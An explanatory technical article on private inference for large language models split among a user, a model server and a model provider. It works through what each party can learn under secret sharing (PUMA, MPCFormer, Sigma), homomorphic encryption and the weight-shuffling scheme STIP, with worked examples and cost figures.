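# Three-party private inference for large language models: what the user, the model server and the model provider each learn

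## The three roles and what it means for a party to learn something

Private inference techniques run a trained model on someone's data without showing the data to whoever runs the model, and usually without showing the model to whoever supplies the data. Most research assumes two parties, a customer and a company. Services built on large language models often involve three, because the company that trained the model rents computers from another company.

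The user has a private prompt and should receive the answer. The model provider trained the model and owns its weights, the numbers that training produced. The model server owns the hardware and runs the computation, but has no secret of its own to protect. Suppose a hospital (the user) wants summaries of its patients' notes. A small firm (the provider) has fine-tuned an existing language model, which means training it further, on clinical text. The firm rents graphics processors from a cloud company (the server). The hospital doesn't want either company to read the notes, and the firm doesn't want the hospital or the cloud company to copy its weights.

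Papers number and name these roles differently. *STIP* describes a system that runs a model on shuffled weights and inputs. In it, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the "model developer" P1, the "model server" P2 and the "data owner" P3. They took the three-way split from two services of their own, a campus-security chatbot at the University of Science and Technology of China and an in-car assistant for the carmaker NIO. Their own machines could handle the training but could not serve hundreds of thousands of drivers, so they turned to third-party clouds. In both projects they started from openly published weights. Many firms like the one in the example would do the same, and the cloud can download those weights too. It would then have a model closely related to the secret one before any protocol begins.

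### What each party sees without protection

In ordinary hosting, the firm copies its weights to the cloud and the hospital sends its notes over an encrypted connection. The cloud's machine decrypts the notes and holds them, the summaries and the weights in readable form, so the cloud could copy all of them. The firm can also read the notes if it administers the software on the rented machines. The hospital sees only its own prompts and answers.

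In on-device deployment, the firm instead ships the weights to the hospital's computers. The notes never leave the building, but anyone with access to those computers can copy the weights from storage or memory.

Two of the roles can also belong to one party:

- **Provider and server.** The company that trained the model also runs it. It needs no protection for its weights except against the user, and the user's prompt is fully exposed to it. Yuan and colleagues give ChatGPT as the example, and mention that Samsung banned online chatbots after a leak of sensitive code.
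- **Provider and user.** A hospital or a university laboratory trains its own model and rents a cloud to run it. Both secrets have the same owner, who wants to keep them from the cloud.
- **User and server.** This is on-device deployment, where only the weights need protecting.

Most of the research studies the case where the provider and server are the same party. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, audited 62 systems and classed 27 as two-party and 16 as client-server. Six more used several servers, and another six used an outside helper.

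### One pass through a decoder

The information that could leak depends on the intermediate values the computation produces. Chatbots run on decoders, a type of Transformer network that predicts the next token from the ones before it. In the notation of Yuan and colleagues, a prompt has n tokens, the vocabulary has s tokens, each token becomes a vector of d numbers, and the model has L layers. One pass through the model goes as follows.

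1. The tokenizer cuts the note into n tokens. The embedding table, a matrix with one row of d numbers for every token in the vocabulary, supplies a row for each. Adding information about each token's position gives the embedding x, a matrix of n rows and d columns.
2. The first layer multiplies x by three weight matrices to get queries, keys and values: Q = xWq, K = xWk, V = xWv.
3. The attention scores are QKᵀ/√k + M, where k is a constant of the model. The score in row i and column j governs how much token i draws on token j. The mask M puts minus infinity wherever j comes after i, so that no token draws on a later one. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and the attention output is u = softmax(QKᵀ/√k + M)VWo.
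4. Normalisation follows: v = LayerNorm(u + x). LayerNorm rescales each row to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies by learned numbers γ and adds learned numbers β.
5. The feed-forward block treats each token separately: z = ReLU(vW1)W2, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second normalisation gives the layer's output, y = LayerNorm(z + v).
6. The output y is the input x of the next layer. Its rows are the hidden states, one per token. After L layers a last matrix gives the logits, o = yWc, which score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token.

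GPT-2 and the LLaMA models normalise the input of each block instead of the output, and LLaMA uses a simpler normalisation, but the same objects appear. To write a whole summary, the model repeatedly picks a token from the last row of logits, appends it to the text and runs again. Computing each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them.

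| Object | Size | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding x | n × d | The prompt: anyone with the embedding table can match rows to tokens |
| Q, K, V | n × d each | The prompt, to a party that knows the weights; the weights, to a party that knows x |
| Attention scores | n × n | Which parts of the prompt bear on which others |
| Hidden states y | n × d per layer | The prompt, in altered form |
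| KV cache | 2 × n × d per layer | The prompt and the answer so far, for as long as the server keeps the cache |
| Logits o | n × s | The answer, and the alternatives the model ranked below it |
| Wq, Wk, Wv, Wo, W1, W2, Wc, γ, β | fixed by the model | The provider's asset |

The keys, K = xWk, can leak either the prompt or the weights. If Wk is square and invertible, a party that knows it can recover x from K and look up the tokens. A party that knows x and sees K for enough different tokens can solve for Wk. Designers therefore have to treat hiding the prompt and hiding the weights as one problem, and consider what a party already knows before exposing an intermediate result to it.

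### Views, curiosity and collusion

The textbook *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines a party's view as its private input, its random choices and all the messages it receives. A party can learn only what it can compute from its view. In ordinary hosting, the cloud's view contains every row of the table above.

A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly and then tries to learn what it can from its view. A malicious party may do anything, including sending false messages. Colluding parties pool their views, and they can do this while remaining semi-honest, for example when one company gives the other a log file.

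Nearly all the designs for language models assume semi-honest parties. Das and colleagues counted 55 such systems among their 62, with four that handle malicious parties and three that were unclear. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, calls this a very weak adversary model and gives an example of how it fails. In one standard protocol, a sender holds two secret bits and a receiver should learn only one, of its choice. The receiver is supposed to send two numbers and know how to decode only one of them. If it constructs the numbers so that it can decode both, it learns both bits, and the sender can't detect this. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS*, write that a party that deviates, for instance by refusing to send data, can stop the inference while the data stays private. That is true of refusing to send data, but Lindell's example shows that other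 deviations can expose private data.

Protocols that assume semi-honest parties are still useful. They are often the first step towards stronger protocols, and as Evans and colleagues point out, they suit an organisation that behaves honestly today but cannot promise that nobody will break into its storage later.

### The standard: a view that someone could have made up

Cryptographers define security by comparing the protocol with an imaginary one in which all parties hand their inputs to a perfectly trusted outsider, who computes the result and returns to each party only what it is due. The hospital hands over the note and gets the logits back, the firm hands over the weights and gets nothing, and the cloud hands over nothing and gets nothing. Evans and colleagues reject the alternative of listing what a party must not find out, such as the patient's name, the diagnosis or the third row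 of Wk, because nobody can tell when such a "laundry list" is complete.

A real protocol is secure if no party gains more from it than from the imaginary one. The proof takes the form of a simulator, an efficient algorithm that receives only a party's own input and output and has to produce a fake view. For every party i,

Simᵢ(inputᵢ, outputᵢ) ≈ viewᵢ,

where ≈ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart except with negligible probability. If the party could have written its view by itself, the view taught it nothing. For colluding parties, the simulator receives the inputs and outputs of all of them and has to fake their combined view. This short form, together with a requirement that the output be correct, suffices for a deterministic function such as the one from prompt to logits. If the protocol itself picks the next token at random, then under Lindell's definition the simulated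 view must match jointly with everyone's outputs.

The standard is strictest for the server. It has no input and no output, so its simulator gets only public facts, and everything the server receives must look like something one could generate without the note or the weights. In practice, much is public. Das and colleagues found that "model privacy" covers the weights, while the architecture, matrix sizes and prompt length usually stay visible. The standard is looser for the hospital, because its simulator receives the answer. The hospital may learn anything about the weights that the answers reveal.

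Papers on faster designs often base their security argument on the number of possible keys. Shuffling the d columns of x allows d! orders, and Yuan and colleagues put the server's chance of guessing the right one at 1/d!. For LLaMA2-7B, d is 4,096, and 4,096! has about 13,000 digits. An attacker cannot try every order, but may not have to. A newspaper cryptogram that swaps each letter for another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, yet readers solve it from letter frequencies. Likewise, if a token's vector is (0.2, −1.3, 0.7, 0.5) and the server receives (0.7, 0.2, 0.5, −1.3), it has all four values without their original order. A server that also knows the vectors for "flu" and "HIV" can sort the values in each vector and see which token matches. A simulator that has never seen the note could not have produced those values, so a plain shuffle fails the standard however large d is.

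A record of failed attacks is an even weaker guarantee. Yuan and colleagues report that their system processed more than 100 million tokens on a commercial cloud over three months with no reported privacy incidents. But if a semi-honest server copied its own memory, there would be no incident to report. Their laboratory tests are better evidence because they tried a specific attack method with a specific attacker. The tests rule out that method, but others have since appeared. Das and colleagues list attacks from 2026 that recover weights from shuffling schemes and inputs from the intermediate results of split models.

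### Secret shares and enclaves

Additive secret sharing meets the simulation standard. For example, a hospital can split a patient's age, 37, between two computers. It draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 81, then picks 56 as the second number, so that the sum, 137, ends in 37. It sends 81 to one computer and 56 to the other. Whatever the age, each computer is equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 99, so its simulator only has to draw one at random. Anyone who has both numbers can add them and keep the last two digits to recover the age.

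The computers can also calculate with the shares. If a second secret, 20, becomes 65 and 55, the first computer adds 81 + 65 and keeps 46, and the second adds 56 + 55 and keeps 11. Those are shares of 57, the correct sum, and neither computer has sent a message. Multiplying by a public number works the same way. Multiplying two secrets is harder, because (81 + 56) × (65 + 55) contains the terms 81 × 55 and 56 × 65, whose factors are on different computers. The computers have to exchange messages, often using Beaver triples, which are shares of two random numbers a and b and their product ab, prepared in advance.

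*CRYPTGPU* (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021), a system for image-recognition models, uses 64-bit numbers in place of two digits. It describes a setting where clients share their inputs among three independent cloud companies, which jointly act as the server. Each company holds two of the three shares, which makes multiplication take fewer resources but lets any two companies reconstruct everything, so here too Li and colleagues stress that the security depends on who colludes.

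An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. A remote party can ask for attestation, a report signed by the hardware about which software the enclave is running. That party still has to trust the manufacturer and assume there are no side channels, such as timing.

### Why separate the provider from the server?

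The provider and the server are separate partly because many firms cannot afford to serve their own models. The separation also makes more efficient designs possible. Yuan and colleagues report that CipherGPT, a protocol between a user and a single company, needs more than 25 minutes and 90 GiB of traffic to generate one token with the small model GPT-2. When the provider is not the server, it can disguise the weights and give the user a matching key for disguising the prompt, and the server can compute on the disguised numbers at almost full speed. If one company held both roles, it would have both the key and the disguised prompt, so it could recover the original prompt.

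The security guarantee then depends on the provider and the server not pooling their views. This is an assumption about the two organisations, including their contracts, staff and interests, and no theorem can guarantee it. Yuan and colleagues accept that the user's prompt may be compromised if the assumption fails.

There are decent reasons to separate the model provider from the model server. The provider's weights are its main asset, and it does not want to hand them to a cloud company. Using two organisations also means an attacker has two targets to breach. Evans and colleagues describe splitting a secret between two hosts with different software and staff, so that one break-in or one corrupt employee is not enough to expose it.

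But the firm's interest in keeping its weights secret does much less to protect the hospital's notes than it does to protect the weights. To expose the notes, the cloud only has to forward the disguised prompts to the firm, which made the key and can use it to read them. The firm's weights stay as secret as before, so the incentive argument gives the firm no reason to refuse.

The assumption is weakest in the most common arrangement, where the firm rents virtual machines and installs the inference software on them itself. The disguised prompts then arrive in the memory of a program that the firm wrote and can update at will. By adding one line of logging, the firm can see everything the server sees, without anyone at the cloud company colluding or even knowing. For the hospital's purposes, theporovider and the server are then a single party. Keeping them separate requires the cloud company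 to run its own inference software and give the firm no access to it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers something close to that in Bedrock, which hosts models from many companies. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, each provider's model sits in a dedicated account that the provider cannot access. AWS also limits its own staff under what *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes as a "zero operator access" model, with exceptions for particular language models. Bedrock does not disguise the prompts, so the hospital would be relying on these rules alone.

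The rules for sharing AWS customers' text with model providers changed twice in 2026. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the June version of AWS's *Data retention* limited them to customers who agreed to share prompts and answers with Anthropic for up to 30 days. InfoQ (2026) noted that this data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier model on the service. Securosis, a security consultancy, complained that the two companies gave different accounts of where the retained text was stored. By November, the current version of AWS's *Data retention* described the sharing mode as "legacy" and stated that AWS does not share content with providers. AWS now keeps the text from the Fable models for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review it. Within five months, changes in terms and settings had given the provider access to customers' text, then withdrawn it and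 given access to the server's reviewers instead.

Outsiders can also force the pooling. Securosis pointed out that Anthropic, as an American company, falls under the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that such companies hold abroad. If the provider and the server are in the same jurisdiction, authorities there could order both to hand over their data and so obtain both views.

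Apple's Private Cloud Compute has no second organisation. Apple trains the models and owns the servers, and it relies on custom chips and a hardened operating system to keep its own administrators from accessing users' data. Yuan and colleagues treat this as equivalent to having two parties that do not collude. The equivalence holds only while the hardware is secure, so users must trust Apple's engineering instead of trusting two companies not to collude.

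## PUMA: three servers compute on secret shares

Secret sharing can hide both the prompt and the weights from every machine that runs the model. PUMA, a system from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, splits the computation among three servers, each of which handles only random-looking parts of the numbers. In *PUMA*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) describe what they believe was the first run of LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion weights, under secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate on data that none of them can read. A single server learns little beyond the model's architecture and the length of the prompt, but generating each token takes minutes.

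The design has five participants: a model owner (the provider), a client (the user) and three computing parties, P0, P1 and P2, which together act as the model server. In the hospital example, the firm splits every weight into shares and sends them to three cloud companies. The hospital does the same with the token numbers of a patient's note. The companies run the model on the shares, and each sends its shares of the answer to the hospital, which adds them up. The firm gets nothing back and can go offline once it has delivered the weights.

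### Replicated sharing and multiplication

To share a number x, its owner draws x0 and x1 at random and picks x2 so that

x = x0 + x1 + x2 (mod 2⁶⁴).

P0 receives x0 and x1, P1 receives x1 and x2, and P2 receives x2 and x0. Cryptographers call this 2-out-of-3 replicated sharing, and CRYPTGPU uses the same arrangement for image models. The example below keeps only the last two digits of each sum, instead of 64 bits. The hospital's number is x = 12, split into 45, 88 and 79, which add up to 212. The firm's weight is y = 7, split into 31, 64 and 12, which add up to 107.

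| Server | Parts of x | Parts of y |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | 45, 88 | 31, 64 |
| P1 | 88, 79 | 64, 12 |
| P2 | 79, 45 | 12, 31 |

Addition takes no messages, as with two shares. For multiplication, the servers need the nine products in

xy = (x0 + x1 + x2)(y0 + y1 + y2).

Each server holds two parts of each number, so each of these products has both factors together on at least one server, and the servers can divide the work. If each server held only one part of each number, six of the products would have their factors on different servers.

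1. Each server computes three of the products and adds them. P0 computes z0 = x0y0 + x1y0 + x0y1 = 45×31 + 88×31 + 45×64 = 7,003 and keeps the last two digits, 03. P1 computes z1 = x1y1 + x2y1 + x1y2 and keeps 44. P2 computes z2 = x2y2 + x0y2 + x2y0 and keeps 37. The three results add up to 84, which is 12 × 7.
2. Each server adds a random mask to its result. The three masks sum to zero, for example 52, 17 and 31, which add up to 100. The masked results are 55, 61 and 68.
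3. P0 sends 55 to P2, P1 sends 61 to P0, and P2 sends 68 to P1. Every server now holds two of the three parts of 84, in the same pattern as before, and can use them in the next operation.

The servers can make the masks without exchanging messages by using pseudorandom functions, as *Private Speech Classification with Secure Multiparty Computation* (Bittner, De Cock and Dowsley, 2020) explains for the same scheme. Each pair of servers agrees on a seed in advance, so each server holds two seeds. For every multiplication, a server generates a number from each seed and adds one and subtracts the other. Each number is added by one server and subtracted by another, so the masks sum to zero.

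Large matrix products require little communication in this scheme. One entry of xWk in LLaMA-7B is a sum of 4,096 products, but each server can add up its local results before masking and sending anything, so it sends only one number for the whole sum.

The weights and hidden states are fractions, so PUMA multiplies them by 2¹⁸ and rounds to whole numbers. For example, 1.5 becomes 393,216. The product of two such numbers contains the factor 2¹⁸ twice, so the servers must run another small protocol after each multiplication to remove the extra 18 bits.

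### What one server learns, and what two learn

P0 holds 45 and 88 and lacks the third part of x. If that part is 79, x is 12, and if it is 17, x is 50. Each possible value of x corresponds to exactly one missing part, and all missing parts are equally likely because the owner chose at random, so P0's two parts reveal nothing about the hospital's number.

The masks also prevent the messages from revealing anything. If P1 sent its result without a mask, P0 would receive 44 and could subtract x1y1, since it knows both factors. It would find that 64x2 + 88y2 ends in 12, which rules out most combinations of x and y. With the mask, P0 receives 61, which was as likely as any other number. A simulator for P0 only needs to draw random numbers, so the design meets the standard that a plain shuffle fails. Each layer starts and ends with shares of this kind, so the same argument applies to a model of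 any depth.

Any two servers together have all three parts. If P0 and P1 pool their views, they can read the prompt, the answer, every hidden state and every weight. They can also do this after the inference. The shares of the weights stay on the companies' disks for as long as the service runs, and two companies that kept copies could combine them years later.

The provider and one server together can't read the prompt, because they hold only two of its three parts. The user and one server can't recover the weights for the same reason. In designs that disguise the prompt with the provider's key, the provider and one server can read everything. Dong and colleagues mention that the model owner and the client may also act as computing parties. This weakens the protection, because a provider that runs P0 itself needs help from only one of the other two companies to read the hospital's notes.

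The companies running the servers must also be independent of each other. Dong and colleagues ran their tests on three machines from Alibaba Cloud, which is fine for measuring speed, but in a real service one operator would then hold all the shares. Their guarantee covers a single semi-honest server, and they exclude attacks based on the model's answers.

### Softmax, GeLU, LayerNorm and the embedding lookup

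Sums and products make up most of the arithmetic in a language model but account for only a small part of the running time and network traffic under secret sharing. *MPCFORMER* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2022) measured this on BERT-base, an older Transformer that reads text but does not generate it. With 512 tokens, the model took under a second without secret sharing and 59 seconds with it. Matrix multiplication took 2.5 seconds and 3.5 GB of traffic. Softmax took 34.1 seconds and 50.3 GB, and GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, took 9.6 seconds and 14.8 GB. Softmax and GeLU contain many comparisons and long chains of multiplications. In the system tested, a multiplication needs one round of messages and a comparison of two numbers needs seven.

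PUMA replaces these functions with approximations that are easier to compute and close enough to the originals for the model to work without retraining. GeLU(x) is almost 0 when x is below −4 and almost equal to x when x is above 3. In between, PUMA uses a degree-three polynomial up to −1.95 and a degree-six polynomial after that. At x = 1, the second polynomial gives 0.833, while the true value is 0.841. The largest error is about 0.014.

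The servers can't evaluate only the formula for the range x falls in, as an ordinary program would, because the choice would reveal something about x. Instead, they use their shares to compare x with −4, −1.95 and 3, which gives them bits that none of them can read. Then they evaluate every formula, multiply each result by the bit for its range and add the products. All but one of the products are zero, so the sum is the result for the range x falls in.

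For softmax, the servers first find the largest score in a row by comparisons and subtract it, so that all the inputs to the exponential are negative. They set the exponential to zero below −14, where its value is too small for 18 bits after the point. Elsewhere they use

exp(x) ≈ (1 + x/32)³²,

which takes five squarings. At x = −1 this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. Dividing every entry by the sum of the row would take n divisions, and division is slow on shares. PUMA computes the reciprocal of the sum once and multiplies each entry by it. LayerNorm gets the same treatment: the servers compute one inverse square root for each row and multiply the row by it.

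An ordinary model looks up a token's embedding by reading one row of a table, which takes no arithmetic. A server that sees which row is read learns the token, so PUMA has to use every row. For each prompt token, the servers test its secret number for equality with every token number in the vocabulary. This produces a list of secret bits with a single 1, and multiplying the list by the shared embedding table gives shares of the right row. MPCFormer has the user prepare the list instead, which reduces traffic. With 64 input tokens on GPT-2, PUMA sends slightly more data than MPCFormer.

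The approximations have little effect on accuracy. On three text-classification tasks, the scores of BERT and the related model RoBERTa changed by at most 0.011. For GPT-2, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by at most about 0.02. LLaMA-7B produced the same tokens as it does without protection.

### PUMA's cost per token

For LLaMA-7B, Dong and colleagues used three servers, each with 128 processor threads, 1 TB of memory and no graphics processors. They report a bandwidth of 20 GB and a round-trip time of 0.1 milliseconds.

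| Tokens in | Tokens out | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 122 s | 0.9 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 200 s | 1.8 GB |
| 8 | 2 | 365 s | 3.9 GB |

The second output token added 164 seconds. At that rate, a 200-token summary of a patient's note would take about nine hours, plus the time to read the note. Servers run by independent companies would probably be slower, because a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds is typical of machines in the same building, and the servers have to wait for each other at every step of every approximation.

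### Beaver triples and the dealer

MPCFormer needs only two computing parties, the user and the provider. Each side holds only one share of every number, so the parties can't form all the products locally as PUMA's servers do. They multiply with Beaver triples, the pre-made shares of random numbers a and b and their product c = ab. To multiply x and y, the parties first compute

ε = x − a and δ = y − b

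on their shares and reveal both results to each other. Since x = a + ε and y = b + δ,

xy = (a + ε)(b + δ) = c + εb + δa + εδ.

Both parties know ε and δ and hold shares of a, b and c, so each can compute its share of the right-hand side on its own, with one of them adding the term εδ.

With x = 12 and y = 7 again, and a = 58, b = 93 and c = 94 (the last two digits of 58 × 93), the parties reveal ε = 54 and δ = 14. Suppose the user's shares of a, b and c are 20, 71 and 15, and the provider's are 38, 22 and 79. The user computes 15 + 54×71 + 14×20 + 54×14 and keeps the last two digits, 85. The provider computes 79 + 54×22 + 14×38 and keeps 99. The two results add up to 184, and the last two digits are 84, which is 12 × 7.

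The parties learn nothing about 12 and 7 from the numbers 54 and 14 as long as a and b are random and unknown to both. Each triple can be used for only one multiplication, because if the parties used the same a for two secrets, they could subtract one value of ε from the other and learn the difference between the secrets.

The user and the provider can generate the triples jointly with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, or with other public-key methods, but these methods are slow and a language model needs enormous numbers of triples. CrypTen, the software underneath MPCFormer, instead relies on a dealer, a third party that generates a, b and c, hands out the shares and takes no further part. The dealer receives no shares of the prompt or the weights, and no messages from the other two parties except their requests for triples. It sees only those requests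 and the random numbers it generated. The number and sizes of the triples requested reveal the model's architecture and the length of the prompt.

The dealer can still expose the prompt by colluding with the provider, or the weights by colluding with the user. If it tells the provider that a was 58, the provider adds the 54 it has already seen and gets 112, so x is 12. If it tells the user that b was 93, the user adds 14 and gets the weight, 7. The same works for every multiplication in every layer. If the dealer drew all its numbers from one random seed, it only has to pass on the seed.

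As long as the dealer doesn't collude with the firm or the cloud company, the hospital is better protected here than in PUMA, because its own machine holds one of the two shares of every number. If the firm rents its side of the computation from a cloud company, the two can pool everything they have and still not read the notes. The firm is less protected, because the hospital and the cloud company together would have both shares of the weights. The hospital also has to run a powerful machine and exchange gigabytes of data during each inference. Li, Shao and colleagues gave each side a server with one V100 graphics processor and a 10-gigabit connection.

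MPCFormer saves time by changing the model. It replaces GeLU with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5 and softmax with

(x + c)² / Σ(x + c)²,

where c is a constant. Neither expression needs a comparison, but they are poor imitations. At x = −4 the first one gives 1.5, where GeLU is close to zero. The provider therefore has to retrain the model, using the original as a teacher. On a set of film reviews, the altered BERT-base ran 5.3 times faster with about the same accuracy. On the broader GLUE benchmark, it ran 2.2 times faster and kept 97% of the original's performance. Dong and colleagues compared PUMA with MPCFormer without these replacements and found PUMA 1.3 to 2.7 times faster.

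### Faster systems since PUMA

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) still cites PUMA's figure of about five minutes per LLaMA-7B token for secure computation, and about eight minutes for BumbleBee, another system that runs on ordinary processors. Both numbers are out of date as measures of what is possible. In *Sigma*, Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues (2024) report that their system for two parties and a dealer processes a 128-token prompt with Llama2-7B and produces the next token in 23 seconds, or 38 seconds with the 13-billion-weight version. The two machines had one A6000 graphics processor each and a 9.4-gigabit connection with a delay of 0.05 milliseconds. They exchanged 12 GB for the smaller model and 19 GB for the larger. The smaller model's traffic was about 0.1 GB per prompt token, less than half of PUMA's.

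Sigma gets this speed from function secret sharing, in which the dealer prepares whole functions for the two parties to evaluate. The dealer picks a secret mask r for each value x in the computation, and both parties see only x + r. If the next step is to apply a function g, the dealer takes the function that subtracts r, applies g and adds a new mask r′, and splits it into two keys. Each party evaluates its key on x + r by itself. The parties then exchange their results, which add up to g(x) + r′. This replaces many rounds of messages with local computation, which graphics processors do quickly.

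The dealer has correspondingly more work. For a 128-token prompt, Llama2-7B evaluates SiLU, its counterpart to GeLU, about 45 million times. Sigma's CPU version uses 1.46 KB of key per evaluation, or roughly 66 GB for this function alone. The GPU version needs less, but in both versions the keys work only once, and the 23 seconds exclude the time to prepare them. The dealer also knows every mask, so either party could read the other's secrets with the dealer's help.

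Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) report the best recent result for this approach in *FuseFSS*, which merges the separate protocols for each function into one common form. On BERT and GPT-style models, it runs 1.24 to 1.5 times faster than Sigma, with 9% to 16% less traffic. If Llama2-7B gained as much, it would take 15 to 19 seconds per token, still with a dealer and not counting preparation. By default, they treat the weights as public, though they write that the method also works with secret-shared weights. PermLLM and Centaur avoid much of the overhead by computing the difficult functions on shuffled values. PermLLM sends these values to the user, while Centaur shuffles the weights as well.

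All these times assume that the parties follow the protocol. Protocols that protect against malicious parties usually attach a check to each number. In the standard two-party method, as Bittner and colleagues describe it, the parties hold shares of a secret key α and, for each secret x, shares of both x and αx. A party that adds an error e to its share of x would have to add αe to its share of αx to pass the check, but it doesn't know α. Their system classified a short speech recording with a small network in 0.26 seconds assuming semi-honest parties, and in about 1.6 seconds with protection against malicious ones. The gap may be closing for Transformers. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that Mosformer, which resists malicious parties, runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading semi-honest systems, again without counting preparation.

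### Protecting only the prompt

Much of the overhead disappears if the weights are public. This doesn't help the firm in the example, whose fine-tuned weights are its main asset, but it would suit a hospital that is happy to use an open-weight model. If the user splits x into shares x1 and x2 and sends one to each of two servers, each server can multiply its share by the public matrix W at normal speed. The results add up to Wx, because Wx1 + Wx2 = W(x1 + x2), and the servers don't need to use triples or exchange messages.

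*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol in which the user outsources inference on an open-weight model to two servers. The servers may be malicious but must not collude, because they could read the prompt by combining what they each see. The protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than Sigma, and the servers do no more work than they would for ordinary inference. The user can run Llama 2-70B, a 140 GB model, with 179 MB of local storage.

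The user can also check the result using information that the model provider publishes alongside the weights. Unlike in PUMA, the provider has no secret to protect, but the user relies on it for correct answers. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that whoever sets up the verification must not collude with the server that does the computing, or the user might accept a false answer.

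Maverick itself needs only one server. The user adds a random mask x′ to x, the server returns W(x + x′), and the user subtracts Wx′ to get Wx. Computing Wx′ from scratch would take as much work as computing Wx. Maverick therefore builds each mask from a few columns of a public matrix and multiplies that whole matrix by W in advance, so the user only has to combine a few stored columns of the product. The user's side computes attention and the other nonlinear functions, and waits for the server at every matrix product. With graphics processors linked inside a data centre and masks prepared ahead of time, the user's side took 19 to 27 milliseconds per token on the 72-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. Over an ordinary internet connection, the repeated waits would add more delay. Maverick also needs much more storage on the user's side than the two-server protocol does.

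Homomorphic encryption removes both the collusion problem and the constant exchange of messages. The user encrypts the prompt and keeps the key. A single server computes on the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B this way on one H100 GPU. A 128-token prompt took 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method of packing the numbers that they adapted to the same model.

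Fan and colleagues state that their system does not protect the weights, which the server holds in readable form. A provider with secret weights would have to run the server itself or trust the company that does. The user also needs the embedding table, because the lookup happens before encryption. The effect on answer quality is not fully settled. Replacing the nonlinear functions with polynomials raised perplexity from 12.67 to 12.79 in an unencrypted test, but the paper leaves the encrypted model's figure blank. In one encrypted test, all three runs gave the expected next token.

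The times in the following table come from different hardware and show only the rough scale.

| System | Who computes | What it hides | Who must not collude | Time to the next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three servers | Prompt and weights | Any two servers | 200 s (LLaMA-7B, 8 tokens in) |
| Sigma | User and provider | Prompt and weights | The dealer with either party | 23 s plus preparation (Llama2-7B, 128 tokens in) |
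| Gupta, Katz and Miers | Two servers | Prompt | The two servers | 11 to 14 times faster than Sigma |
| Fan and colleagues | One server | Prompt | Nobody | 366 s (Llama 3 8B, 128 tokens in) |

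## STIP: a server runs a model whose weights and inputs have been shuffled

STIP hides the prompt and the weights by reordering their numbers instead of splitting them into shares. The provider shuffles the model's weights with secret keys and gives each user a matching key for their prompts. The server then runs an ordinary language model on the shuffled numbers at nearly full speed. Generating a token with LLaMA2-7B takes about 30 milliseconds, compared with minutes for PUMA. However, the server receives much more information than it would from random-looking shares, because it holds every value of every hidden state in a different order and sees the model's true attention scores.

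Yuan, Zhang and Li first described the design in *Secure Transformer Inference*, a November 2023 preprint. They split the role of model owner in earlier two-party protocols between a developer such as OpenAI, which has the weights, and a cloud platform such as Microsoft's Azure, which has the computers. In a longer version, *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023), they added more keys and the first experiments. They also acknowledged that the design suits companies like Google poorly, because they both develop models and run the cloud. Yuan and colleagues presented the current version, with enclaves and a commercial deployment, at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026.

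### Permutation matrices

A permutation matrix π has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by π reorders its coordinates. If the rows of π are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), then (a, b, c)π = (c, a, b). The transpose πᵀ restores the original order, so ππᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying a weight matrix by πᵀ on the left reorders its rows in the same way as π reorders the coordinates of a vector.

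A function f is equivariant to permutations if f(xπ) = f(x)π, which means that shuffling before the function gives the same result as shuffling after it. ReLU is equivariant because it treats each number separately. LayerNorm needs a small adjustment. The mean and spread of a vector don't depend on the order of its coordinates, but each of the learned numbers in γ and β belongs to a particular coordinate. If the provider shuffles γ and β as well, then

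LayerNorm(xπ; γπ, βπ) = LayerNorm(x; γ, β)π.

Stronger disguises are harder to use with a Transformer. A rotation, for example, mixes the coordinates, and applying ReLU after mixing gives a different result from applying it before. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) rotates the hidden states instead of shuffling them. This required changing the model's normalisation and fine-tuning the model again, and the method still uses a permutation inside the feed-forward block. Shuffling works on most existing Transformers without changes, though not on convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring coordinates.

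### From the provider's keys to the user's answer

The provider sets up the service once:

1. It draws a random permutation π for the d coordinates of the hidden states and another, πc, for the s tokens of the vocabulary. For each layer it also draws three inner permutations, π1, π2 and π3.
2. It shuffles the weights with these keys and sends the result to the server.
3. It sends π, πc and the embedding table to every registered user.

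When the hospital wants a summary, the messages are as follows:

1. The hospital's computer cuts the note into tokens, looks up their embeddings and adds the position information to get x. It reorders the columns and sends xπ to the server.
2. The server runs the shuffled model on xπ with standard software and returns the shuffled logits, oπc.
3. The hospital's computer reverses πc, picks the next token and sends its embedding, again shuffled with π. The server continues from its KV cache.

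The last two steps repeat for every token of the answer. The server must not learn which token came next, so it has to wait for the user each time, whereas an unprotected service can generate the whole answer on the server.

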